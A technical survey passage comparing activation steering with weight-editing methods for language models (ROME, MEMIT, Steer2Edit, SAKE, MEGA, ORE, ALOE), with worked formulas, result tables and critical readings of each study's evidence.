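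The matrix C⁻¹ separates the two landmarks here. Both keys have 2 as their first entry, but C⁻¹ gives little weight to this match because ordinary keys vary a lot along that coordinate. Without C⁻¹, the gate would be the plain inner product divided by ‖k\*‖², or 3/5, and the other landmark would receive 60% of r.

In a real model, k\* is an average, so the key in any particular prompt is only similar to it. The edit therefore approximates the original steering vector on actual prompts and matches it exactly only when the key equals k\*.

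### Where the two still differ

ROME optimises r for one token, but the edited matrix processes every token in every prompt. Only the gate confines the change to the last token of "Space Needle", so any other token with a similar key will also receive part of r. With steering, the user can choose in code which positions and prompts receive the vector, and can change its strength from one answer to the next.

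A weight edit persists without extra code at run time, but later training can still undo its effect on behaviour, as Glass and colleagues found when they made five models answer more briefly. They amplified a brevity direction in the weights, with a separate strength for each layer, then trained the edited models on ordinary data. The table gives average response lengths in tokens, measured on prompts that asked for a brief summary:

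| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

Brevity survived RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) in all five models. Supervised fine-tuning left it intact in the Llama models, reversed most of it in Qwen and reversed all of it in SOLAR. Yet training did not restore more than 0.79% of what the edit had changed along the steering direction in any of the experiments. The models that regained their old behaviour did so through other changes to the weights. This fits the earlier evidence that several sites can produce the same behaviour, and it means that checking whether an edit is still in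 the weights does not show whether it still works.

How easily an edit can be reversed depends less on whether it changes weights or activations than on whether someone has kept a record of it. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates steering and LoRA as easy to reverse and full fine-tuning as hard. A rank-one edit is as easy to reverse as a LoRA adapter if its editor has saved u and k, since subtracting u kᵀ restores the old matrix. A complete projection erases the part of W that writes along d. That part can't be recovered from the edited matrix, so reversing the projection requires a saved copy of it.

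*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) points out that every row of ROME's ΔW is a multiple of k\*ᵀC⁻¹, so the edit can also reveal information about its key. The paper uses this in an attack that compares candidate keys with the one used to make the edit.

Several constant vectors simply add up to one vector, which shifts every input by the same amount. Gated edits interact through their keys. If a second ROME edit has vector r₂ and gate g₂, the output for the first edited subject becomes

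v₁\* + g₂(k₁\*) r₂

An overlap of g₂(k₁\*) = 0.05 adds only 5% of the second vector. But if someone makes 1,000 further edits with overlaps of that size, and their vectors have equal lengths and unrelated directions, the combined disturbance is about √1000 × 0.05, or 1.6 times the length of a single vector. That is enough to overwhelm the first fact. This is one way damage can build up, and *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) is about models that collapse under successive ROME edits. MEMIT limits the problem by solving for many facts together. With projections, the result of removing two directions one after the other depends on the order, unless the directions are at right angles.

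### Steer2Edit

ROME computes its steering vector for one fact. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from an ordinary steering vector for a general behaviour and distribute it over individual attention heads and MLP neurons as rank-one edits. They compute one vector per layer for the attention block and another for the MLP block, each as a difference of averages. Each component has a matrix W that writes to the stream. For a neuron, this matrix is a single column. The edit is

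ΔW = λ u kᵀ

and the method chooses its three parts in turn.

1. The output direction u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, written v̂. Sun and colleagues require the edit to change the output only along the steering vector, and this leaves no other choice.
2. The input direction k is Wᵀv̂ scaled to length 1. With this choice, the size of the edit's effect rises and falls with how much the component already writes along v̂.
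3. The strength λ depends on the component's alignment score g, the cosine between the steering vector and the component's average output.

The rule for the strength is

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

It comes from maximising the sum, over all components, of gλ minus the penalty ρ(α|λ| + (1 − α)λ²/2). The first part of the penalty sets λ to zero for any component whose score g is no larger than ρα in size, and the second limits the strength of the rest. A larger ρ makes every edit smaller.

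In this example, v̂ = (1, 0), ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, so the threshold and the divisor are both 0.2. The top rows of the three components' matrices are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (−3, 0), and the first entries of their average inputs are 2, 1 and 1.

| Component | Average output | g | λ | Input direction k | Average output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 3 | (1, 0) | (10, 3) |
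| B | (1, 10) | 0.10 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| C | (−3, 4) | −0.60 | −2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 4) |

Component A already pushes towards the behaviour, and the edit strengthens it. B is nearly unrelated to the behaviour, so the edit leaves it unchanged. C pushes away from the behaviour, and the edit reduces that push by two thirds.

The formula has a simpler form that connects it to the exact cases above. Substituting for k gives

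ΔW = a v̂v̂ᵀW, with a = λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖

This is the edit that Glass and colleagues use to amplify or weaken a direction, except that each head and neuron has its own a. It is therefore not equivalent to the steering vector it starts from. A constant vector pushes towards the behaviour on every input, whereas a Steer2Edit edit does so on the average input. If component A writes against v̂ on some prompt, the edit makes it write against v̂ more strongly.

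Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods. The first adds a vector to the output of every block in every layer, the second is contrastive activation addition at one layer, and the third adjusts how it steers according to the activation. They tested three behaviours on six models, two for each behaviour. At matched accuracy on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit outperformed the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on refusing jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning.

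These gains are relative to steering, which also lowers accuracy. Compared with the unedited models, the edits had a clear cost:

| Model and behaviour | Behaviour before | Behaviour after | Accuracy on other tasks before | Accuracy on other tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, refusing jailbreak prompts | 49.9% | 88.2% | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, preferring true answers | 40.3% | 53.1% | 65.8% | 62.7% |

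The search also somewhat favours Steer2Edit because it has three settings to tune, which gives it more chances to find a good trade-off. For most of the baselines, the researchers varied only one strength. They did, however, choose the settings on held-out data.

The ablations test each part of the formula. The table multiplies the average behaviour score by the average accuracy over all six models:

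| Version | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.427 |
| Input direction from the matrix alone | 0.349 |
| Input direction from the average input | 0.309 |
| Equal number of top-scoring components, chosen by a hard cut-off | 0.271 |
| Edits to all components | 0.076 |
| Alignment score without scaling by output size | 0.039 |

Concentrating the edits and putting components on a common scale matter most. The choice of input direction matters less, and in Gemma 2 2B the direction taken from the matrix alone gave a slightly better trade-off than the full method.

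The strongest edits for refusal and truthfulness fell on a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning spread over many MLP neurons. Sun and colleagues interpret these as the components that govern each behaviour. Editing only the attention heads or only the neurons gave the same contrast, which provides some causal support for the broad division. The evidence for individual heads is weaker. The score g measures which way a head's output points on average, not the effect of editing it. The ablations also do not compare the chosen heads with random ones, which performed as well as chosen heads in many of Wang and Veitch's trained edits.

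### A common formula and fitted curves

Several papers go further and describe steering and weight editing within one theory. Xu and colleagues write every method as

y = (W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb)

Fine-tuning changes both W and b, LoRA changes W by a low-rank matrix, and steering changes only b. The formula is algebraically correct, but it doesn't imply that a steering vector can imitate every LoRA adapter, because steering adds the same vector for every input, while the change LoRA makes to the output depends on x.

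The rest of their account describes what happens as the multiplier m grows. For each question, they take one answer that shows the target trait and one that shows its opposite. Preference is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, and utility is the log-odds of their sum. If the answers have probabilities 0.03 and 0.01, preference is ln 3 = 1.10 and utility is ln(0.04/0.96) = −3.18. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, all the methods gave similarly shaped curves. Preference rose roughly linearly for small m and then levelled off, while utility peaked near m = 0 and fell on either side.

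To explain this, Xu and colleagues assume that normal activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that later layers work less well the further an activation is from it. They then fit

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + c

where D(m) is a function that shrinks as m moves away from the surface. The average R² for each model and method was between 0.94 and 0.99. But D has three adjustable numbers for positive m and three more for negative m, so the whole curve has nine, and many smooth curves would fit that well. The fits describe the data accurately without showing that such a surface exists. Utility is also a narrow measure, because a model that gives a good answer in different words from the two references scores badly.

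Their training experiments are more useful for choosing between vectors and weights. In these experiments, the method used to obtain the change affected the score more than whether the change went into the bias or the matrix. On ten AxBench concepts in Gemma, a trained steering vector scored 1.65 out of 2, a LoRA adapter 1.64 and a directly trained weight matrix 1.62, all with the same training objective. A difference of averages scored 1.06.

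### From a prompt to a weight change

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, ask which weight change would replace an instruction in the prompt. Suppose the attention output at some token is a without the instruction and a + δ with it. The matrix W that reads this output should then produce W(a + δ). The rank-one edit

Δ = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

does exactly this, since (W + Δ)a = Wa + Wδ. Adding δ to the bias at the end of the block accounts for the part that bypasses the MLP. Earlier work by some of the same researchers proved that these two changes reproduce the instruction's effect on a transformer block exactly. But each pair of changes is valid for only one token in one context.

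To get a change that works for all tokens, Mazzawi and colleagues choose the one with the smallest squared error over a set of examples. For the bias, the answer is the average of the δ's, which justifies the usual recipe for steering vectors in one specific sense. It is the single vector closest to the individual shifts, though nothing guarantees that it is close enough to produce the behaviour. For the matrix, the answer is

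ΔW = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

This is a sum of rank-one edits followed by the inverse of a matrix of inner products, much as ROME uses C⁻¹. They apply such patches layer by layer and compare the patched Gemma 3 1B, without the instruction, with the original model that has it in the prompt:

| Task | Original model with the instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
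| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

The first row needed only ten examples. The patch also made toxic sentences about as harmless as the instruction did, but preserved less of their meaning. It failed most clearly on the capitals. One likely reason is that the instruction's effect on this task depends strongly on the country, so no single vector and matrix come close to all the individual shifts. Accuracy on the invented pairs also fell considerably when the question was formatted differently from the examples. The theorem is exact for individual tokens, but how well the averaged patch works varies by task and has to be tested.

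### A neuron-level account

Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, compare four methods by the vector Δh that each adds to the residual stream. Changing neurons adds a weighted sum of their output columns, clamping an SAE feature adds a multiple of its decoder direction, and steering adds a multiple of v. They regard fine-tuning as too diffuse to express this way. These formulas are identities, except that the SAE formula omits the reconstruction error, which would also be added to Δh if h were replaced with the SAE's reconstruction, as Han and colleagues describe.

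They then work backwards from Δh to neurons. If W_down is the MLP's output matrix and W_down⁺ its pseudoinverse, W_down⁺Δh is the smallest change in neuron activations that would add Δh to the stream. They divide each neuron's change by its current activation and select the neurons with the largest relative changes. In layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the neurons selected for SAE clamping and for steering overlapped by 66%. The steering neurons overlapped by only 0.4% with those chosen by a method that picks neurons by their effect on the answer.

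Han and colleagues conclude that clamping and steering work similarly. The overlap is weak evidence for this, because both calculations divide by the same activations, and a neuron with an activation near zero gets a very large relative change whatever the direction. A random vector might overlap with both, but they do not report that control. The MLP also has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many different neuron changes produce the same Δh, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest one.

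In their experiments on emotions, clamping in that layer succeeded on 73% of test prompts, and steering succeeded on 62%. They attribute the difference to the more precise information in SAE features. The formulas do not imply this, and in the AxBench experiments, steering with a difference of averages worked better than steering with SAE features. Writing two methods as additions to the same stream lets us compare them, but does not show which one adds the better vector.

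### What steering and fine-tuning can each express

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask when steering can match fine-tuning inside an MLP. They find that, for small changes, steering the MLP's input and changing its first matrices have effects of the same form, but fine-tuning has an extra term from the output matrix. However, most changes to the first matrices have an effect that no shift of the input can reproduce, because these matrices usually have many more rows than the input has entries. Steering after the MLP avoids this problem because it can add any vector, provided that the vector can depend on the input.

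They also show that neither method can replace the other at the end of a block, where the skip path and the MLP output have been added. In a one-dimensional example based on theirs, a block outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise. An input of 2 gives 4, and an input of −1 gives −1.

- Fine-tuning the MLP's output weight gives x + αF(x). With α = 0 the outputs become 2 and −1, but no α changes the second output.
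- Steering that scales the whole output gives β(x + F(x)). With β = 2 the outputs become 8 and −2, but the first is always −4 times the second.

No value of β gives the outputs 2 and −1, and no value of α gives 8 and −2. Using both methods together can produce any pair of outputs. This assumes the MLP's internal features are fixed, so fine-tuning that also changed them could do more.

Adila and colleagues steered the output of each block with a trained adapter, a small network that calculates the shift from the current activation. On average, accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. Training steering and weight changes together, with a constraint that keeps them from learning the same directions, improved on either one alone by up to 3.8%. These results apply to steering that depends on the input, and a constant vector would be much less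 able to match fine-tuning.

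## Changing facts by steering, and predicting when it will work

A steering vector can change a factual answer. Billa steered Gemma 2 2B from "London" towards "Paris" by adding a difference of average activations at layer 22, and the model then completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, 13, had no effect. But a constant vector shifts the model's activations on every prompt, so editing a single fact this way also requires a rule for which prompts to steer.

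### Scope detectors

A scope detector is a rule for deciding whether an edit applies to a prompt. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced an early one as part of an editor called SERAC. SERAC keeps a list of edits and trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a new prompt falls within the scope of each one. If the prompt matches an edit, a separate "counterfactual model" answers, with the best-matching edit added to its input. Otherwise the original model answers.

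*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses steering in place of the second model and a distance in place of the classifier. For each edit, it embeds a set of paraphrases and finds the centre of the embeddings. A new prompt is in scope if its embedding lies within a distance ε of that centre, with ε set to 6.75 for CounterFact. A larger ε catches more paraphrases but also more prompts about other facts. Since each edit has its own centre and steering rule, removing one barely affects the others.

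*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that current editing benchmarks cannot measure how well detectors make this decision.

### SAKE's map from old answers to new ones

Scialanga and colleagues think that many editors generalise badly because they learn each fact from a single prompt. SAKE instead learns from about 100 paraphrases, written by another language model. It records the activation at the last layer and last token under two conditions:

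- For the old answer, the model processes each paraphrase as it stands, and again after an instruction to repeat the sentence with the old answer.
- For the new answer, the instruction tells the model not to mention the old answer and to repeat the sentence with the new one.

SAKE then fits an affine map from the first set of activations to the second:

m(h) = Ah + b

A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2), b = μₜ − Aμₛ

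Here μₛ and Σₛ are the mean and covariance of the old-answer activations, and μₜ and Σₜ are the same for the new-answer activations. This formula comes from optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. It is exact if both sets are normally distributed.

In one dimension, A is the standard deviation of the new-answer activations divided by that of the old-answer activations. Suppose the old-answer activations have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the new-answer activations have mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Then A = 0.5 and b = 9, so an activation of 4 becomes 11 and an activation of 0 becomes 9. Adding the difference between the means would instead raise both by 8 and leave them 4 apart. If the two covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and SAKE reduces to adding a constant vector.

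To see whether the matrix matters, Scialanga and colleagues compared SAKE with a constant vector that used the same detector. These are the results for 2,000 CounterFact edits, applied one at a time:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, constant vector | 85.1% | 35.5% | – |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 97.0% | 84.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.6% | 73.7% | 82.7% |
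| Llama 2 7B, constant vector | 91.1% | 40.7% | – |
| Llama 2 7B, SAKE | 97.7% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 100.0% | 68.2% | 93.5% |

The constant vector changes the answer on most original prompts but on fewer than half of the paraphrases. Making the shift depend on the activation more than doubles the paraphrase score. An affine map can also be written into weights and a bias, as the previous section explained, but the distance rule cannot.

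SAKE acts so late that no layers remain to compute what else follows from the new fact. For example, editing who the US president is should also change the answer to "The son of the US president is". For tests of such implications, Scialanga and colleagues therefore add prompts of this kind to the training set, so someone has to think of them in advance. The method doesn't cover reversed facts.

### Edits that survive an objection

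SAKE's largest advantage over ROME is on prompts that challenge the new fact. These prompts come from *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024), which found that edited models often return to their original answers. When GPT-4 discussed related topics with a chat version of Llama 2 7B edited with MEMIT, the edited model did so in 38% of 50 conversations.

Ma and colleagues also wrote two fixed prompts. One contains the question and the new answer, followed by an objection that this can't be right and a request for the correct answer. The other contains the old answer as a suggestion, followed by a request for the model to reconsider. ROME and MEMIT changed 99.9% of answers on the original prompts, but on these prompts ROME's edits held only 16.9% of the time and MEMIT's 24.2%.

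In the SAKE experiments on Llama 2 7B, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer to 1.3% of the objections and 23.3% of the suggestions, compared with 92.0% and 98.7% with SAKE. This is expected, because once the detector accepts the prompt, SAKE replaces the final activation, and no later layer can adjust the answer in response to the user's objection. Ignoring objections this completely may not be desirable, since some of them will be correct.

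### Choosing layers from successful edits

SAKE steers at the last layer by default. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, choose layers by looking at what changes inside a model when an edit succeeds. Causal tracing examines the model before the edit, whereas their analysis compares the model before and after. For each attention or MLP block, they measure how much its output c raises the log-probability of an answer y when added to the residual stream h:

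C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

They then subtract the unedited model's value from the edited model's. For example, suppose a block raises the probability of "Paris" by 10% before the edit and doubles it afterwards. Its contributions are 0.10 and 0.69, so the edit increased its contribution by 0.59.

Cao and colleagues did this for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, with around 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each. After successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, while attention and MLPs both suppressed the old one. This is consistent with ROME and MEMIT changing only MLP weights, because the measurements are from the last token of the prompt, and ROME relies on attention to carry its change there from the subject. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) goes further and argues that ROME and MEMIT work mainly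 by redirecting attention, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

Cao and colleagues used this pattern to design MEGA. MEGA keeps SAKE's detector and the same kind of map, but applies the map to the residual stream across a range of middle and late layers, just after attention adds its output. It fits each map in a 512-dimensional summary of the activations, which they found more stable than fitting in the full space.

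### How much the average depends on the doubt prompts

Cao and colleagues tested MEGA on 120 CounterFact edits. The results for Llama 2 7B are below, with a last column that leaves out the two doubt scores:

| Method | Accuracy | Paraphrase | Specificity | Objection | Old answer suggested | Average | Average without doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
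| MEMIT | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| SAKE | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| MEGA | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The doubt scores account for about 96% of the gap between MEGA and ROME. Without them, MEGA leads MEMIT by about 0.01, which is too small to mean much with 120 edits. SAKE falls behind both weight editors. In GPT-2 XL, MEGA still leads ROME and SAKE by about 0.04 on the other three scores, mostly because it does better on paraphrases.

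The objection score is also a doubtful measure of whether an edit holds. In GPT-2 XL, one weak version of the method steered only attention outputs in layers 0 to 25. It changed the answer on only 16% of the original prompts but scored 100% on the objection, probably because the objection contains the new answer and slight steering is enough to make the model repeat it.

The second dataset, Popular, tests what else changes after an edit. If the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also change its answers about

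- the profession of Prince's sibling
- the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson, his full name

but not about Prince's mother. Over accuracy and these four tests, MEGA averaged 0.42 on 120 edits to Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.50 for ROME and 0.39 for SAKE. MEGA did better than ROME on the Paisley Park type of question (0.25 against 0.04) but worse on accuracy (0.82 against 0.99) and on leaving other facts about the subject alone (0.33 against 0.53). In GPT-2 XL the order was different, with MEGA and SAKE at 0.50 and ROME at 0.40.

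Scialanga and colleagues had reported much better results for SAKE in Llama 2 on all 885 Popular edits, where it beat ROME on all four tests. The sample may explain part of the difference, and so may the training prompts. Scialanga and colleagues used around 50 implications per edit for Llama, while Cao and colleagues describe using ten, each with slightly perturbed copies.

### Whether the chosen layers matter

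Cao and colleagues also steered other parts of GPT-2 XL in other layers. The table gives the average of the five CounterFact scores:

| Layers steered | Attention output only | Residual stream after attention (MEGA) | MLP output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 15–40 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 22–47 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 31–47 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.23 |

For attention outputs alone, layers 15 to 40 work best, as the analysis of successful edits would suggest. For MEGA, the three later ranges work equally well, so the analysis helps to avoid early layers but not to choose among the later ranges. On Popular, steering GPT-2 XL's residual stream without singling out attention reached 0.56, while the best attention-based version reached 0.50. Cao and colleagues still prefer the attention-based version because it fits their account of how edits work. They seem to have chosen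 the layer ranges using the same 120 edits on which they report results, which would slightly favour MEGA.

Specificity hardly depends on the site. In Llama 2, it was 0.888 for every component steered on CounterFact, including MLP outputs, where steering layers 13 to 31 never produced the new answer. This would make sense if the detector wrongly accepts about 11% of the neighbouring prompts. Any strong intervention would then spoil those answers, wherever it acts, and leave the other 89% unchanged. Improving specificity here would require a better detector.

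### A gated representation edit

SAKE decides once for each prompt. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, decide at each token, with a small trained network that reads the residual stream. If its score s exceeds a threshold τ, a second small network adds a vector that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + g · W_up f(W_down h), where g = 1 if s > τ and 0 otherwise

The method, ORE, does this at four layers without changing the original weights. Yu and colleagues train the gate to open on the subject's tokens and stay closed elsewhere, although they describe it as finding the right positions by itself. The choice of where it opens therefore comes largely from the earlier work on ROME.

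ORE is meant for thousands of edits at once. MEMIT changed 86% of a varied set of facts in Llama 3 8B, but only 71% of 100 French sentences that all had the form "The capital of X is Y". Yu and colleagues think edits with the same wording interfere because their directions overlap. So they estimate the four main directions that similar but unrelated sentences share, and remove those directions from each edit's target direction using the same projection that CAFT applies to activations.

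With 2,000 simultaneous CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B, the scores were:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 94.6% | 69.6% | 88.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 92.9% | 67.3% |
| ReFT | 83.5% | 52.3% | 40.3% |
| ORE | 98.7% | 92.2% | 83.1% |

ORE generalises much better than MEMIT but is somewhat less specific. In a smaller test on zsRE, removing the gate lowered the paraphrase score from 92.2% to 85.8%, but specificity only from 29.0% to 28.6%. The gate exists to keep edits from affecting other facts, so removing it might have been expected to lower specificity more. But zsRE is a poor test of this, because an unedited Llama 3 agrees with only about a third of its specificity answers.

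### An addressed low-rank edit

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, put the detector inside the edited layer. They divide an edit into a "write", the vector that produces the new answer, and an "address", which determines the inputs that receive it. In a ROME edit, the gate g(k) is the address, and it falls off only gradually as inputs become less similar to the key. ALOE trains the address separately. For an edited MLP matrix W, the output becomes

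Wh + Σᵢ uᵢ φ(αᵢ(vᵢ · h̄ − τᵢ))

where uᵢ is the write for edit i, vᵢ its address and h̄ the input scaled to length 1. The function φ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, with values below about 0.001 set to exactly zero.

With αᵢ = 20 and τᵢ = 0.5, an input whose match with the address is 0.7 receives 98% of the write, one with a match of 0.4 receives 12%, and one with a match of 0.1 receives almost nothing. A linear gate would give the last input a seventh as much as the first.

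Li and colleagues train each address on paraphrases that should open the gate and on prompts that shouldn't, including questions about the same subject but a different relation. They then adjust each address using activations from text the model generates. Across three models and three datasets, with up to 1,301 edits, efficacy was at least 95.5% and specificity at least 98.1%, but generalisation was only 21.7% to 47.2%.

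The gates explain this, because in 256 CounterFact cases the right gate opened to 0.86 on average for the original request but only to 0.057 for a rewording. ALOE's high specificity is therefore less impressive than it looks, since a gate that rarely opens has few chances to change other facts. AlphaEdit had the opposite problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 81.3% on CounterFact rewordings but only 32.5% on specificity. Neither method solves the problem of scope, but with ALOE one can at least check whether an edit failed because its gate stayed closed or because its write was wrong.

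### Predicting whether a direction has a usable strength

All of these methods assume that some direction can change the answer without too much damage. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, test whether one can know this in advance. They built 3,000 records from nine question-answering and reasoning datasets. Each record has statements for fitting a direction, three target prompts, three prompts about related knowledge and four about general abilities. On every prompt, they measure the answer margin:

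m = log p(desired answer) − log p(contrasting answer)

They add αv, where v has length 1, to the residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B and record how the three kinds of margin change. Positive α should strengthen the desired answer and negative α should suppress it.

Jing and colleagues also steer with random directions to set a threshold for how much movement counts. They count the target as moved if its margin changes in the intended direction by more than 0.175, which is larger than 95% of the random effects. The thresholds for damage to related knowledge and to general abilities are 0.157 and 0.125. They call a steering strength "clean" if it moves the target without causing either kind of damage.

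One record asks how long a fully polarised set of carbon-13 nuclei takes to decay to twice its equilibrium polarisation. The desired answer is 72.0 seconds and the contrasting one is 56.6. (The usual relaxation formula in fact gives 56.6, but the method only measures movement between the two answers.) A related prompt asks for the relaxation time in the same experiment, and a general one asks about Newton's first law. With a difference of averages at layer 11, the results were:

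- At α = −0.25, the preference for 72.0 seconds fell by enough to count, with no damage.
- No positive strength raised that preference by enough.
- At α = +0.5, the preference for the correct relaxation time fell by enough to count as damage.

The record therefore counts as having both a clean strength and damage to related knowledge. This direction could suppress the answer but not strengthen it.

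Few directions had a clean strength. At layer 7, the best method for finding directions produced a direction with a clean strength in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions. The random figure is above 5% because each direction was tried with two signs and two strengths, which gave it several chances to pass. The gap was much wider in another model, Qwen3.5-2B, where the figures were 31.2% and 7.2%. Fitted directions did not cause clearly more or less damage than random ones.

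### Static measurements and a trial dose

Jing and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict these outcomes at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. They began with basic information, such as the original margins, the dataset and the layer. They added static localisation measures, such as how well the direction separates the two kinds of statement, and finally the margins' response to a trial dose of ±0.1. These are AUROC scores on held-out records, averaged over eight outcomes:

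| Model and number of records | Basic information | With static localisation | With trial dose as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 0.686 | 0.688 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 500 | 0.612 | 0.611 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 500 | 0.621 | 0.634 | 0.805 |
| Ministral 3B, 500 | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.801 |

The trial dose improves the classifier's predictions a lot, while static localisation adds almost nothing. This also holds for datasets and subject areas outside the classifier's training data.

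Predicting from a trial dose is easier than predicting from the static measures, though, because the trial uses the same prompts as the outcome and differs only in strength. If the margin moves in proportion to α, a shift of 0.04 at α = 0.1 becomes 0.20 at α = 0.5, which is over the threshold, so part of the prediction is extrapolation. The method is still useful because a small trial takes little computation. The predictions are also better at ranking cases than at picking out successes. Predictions of whether any clean strength exists had an average precision of 0.33, about three times what guessing would give but still low.

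Billa's results seem to conflict with this, because a static measure, based on reading the answer through the output matrix, worked well there. Across 24 pairs of concepts, its highest value at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Some of that correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are near zero. Without them, it drops to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B but stays above 0.8 in the larger models.

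The results may differ because the static measures capture different things. Most of Jing and colleagues' measures describe how well a direction separates two sets of activations. Billa also trained a classifier to do this, and it was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. Reading an answer through the output matrix comes closer to measuring a direction's effect on the output, which output scores for SAE features are also meant to capture. The results may also differ because Billa compared whole concepts and layers, whereas Jing and colleagues predicted individual records. Causal tracing also did better on averages than on single facts.

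### When to leave the model alone

A prediction is most useful if it can also advise against steering. For a requested increase or decrease in the target margin, Jing and colleagues define the utility of a strength as

u(α) = movement in the requested direction − loss on related knowledge − loss on general abilities

Only falls in the last two margins count as losses. Two models use the trial dose to predict the utility and the probability that the strength is clean. The score for each strength is

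predicted utility + 0.1 × probability of a clean effect − 0.01 × |α|

and the rule picks the strength with the highest score, or abstains if no score is above zero. Suppose the predictions for α = −0.5 are a utility of 0.03 and a clean probability of 0.2, and those for α = −1 are −0.04 and 0.3. The scores are 0.045 and −0.02, so the rule picks −0.5. If the first utility were −0.02 instead, its score would be −0.005 and the rule would abstain.

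They tested the rule on 100 new records with 26 possible strengths. It abstained in 45% of cases when asked to suppress an answer and 39% when asked to strengthen one. The alternative was a fixed strength of 1 in the requested direction, which did more harm than good on average:

| Request | Utility, fixed strength | Utility, rule | Utility, best possible | Related knowledge damaged, fixed | Related knowledge damaged, rule |
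|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress | −0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Strengthen | −0.026 | 0.008 | 0.089 | 5.2% | 2.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from avoiding damage. Doing nothing has a utility of zero, and the rule does significantly better than that only for suppression. It captures less than a sixth of the possible gain. Its main practical advantage is that it needs fewer than three trials per case, while a full search needs 26.

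### From margins to generated text

These scores are all answer margins, and a margin can move without changing what the model writes. If the desired answer's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03 while the other answer's stays at 0.60, the margin increases by 0.41, well over the threshold, but the model will still usually give the other answer. When Jing and colleagues let Qwen3-1.7B write freely, the fitted directions changed the text in about a quarter to a third of cases but never corrected a wrong answer. In Qwen3.5-2B, they corrected seven wrong answers and made ten correct answers wrong. The measurements also transferred only weakly to ROME, so a good place to steer may not be a good place to edit the weights.

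In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) directly predict how steering will affect generated text. They produced 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts such as using emojis or adopting a persona. Another language model labelled each answer as steered too little, steered successfully or steered so much that it no longer made sense. Across all steering strengths, only 11% to 23% of answers were steered successfully, depending on the model and method.

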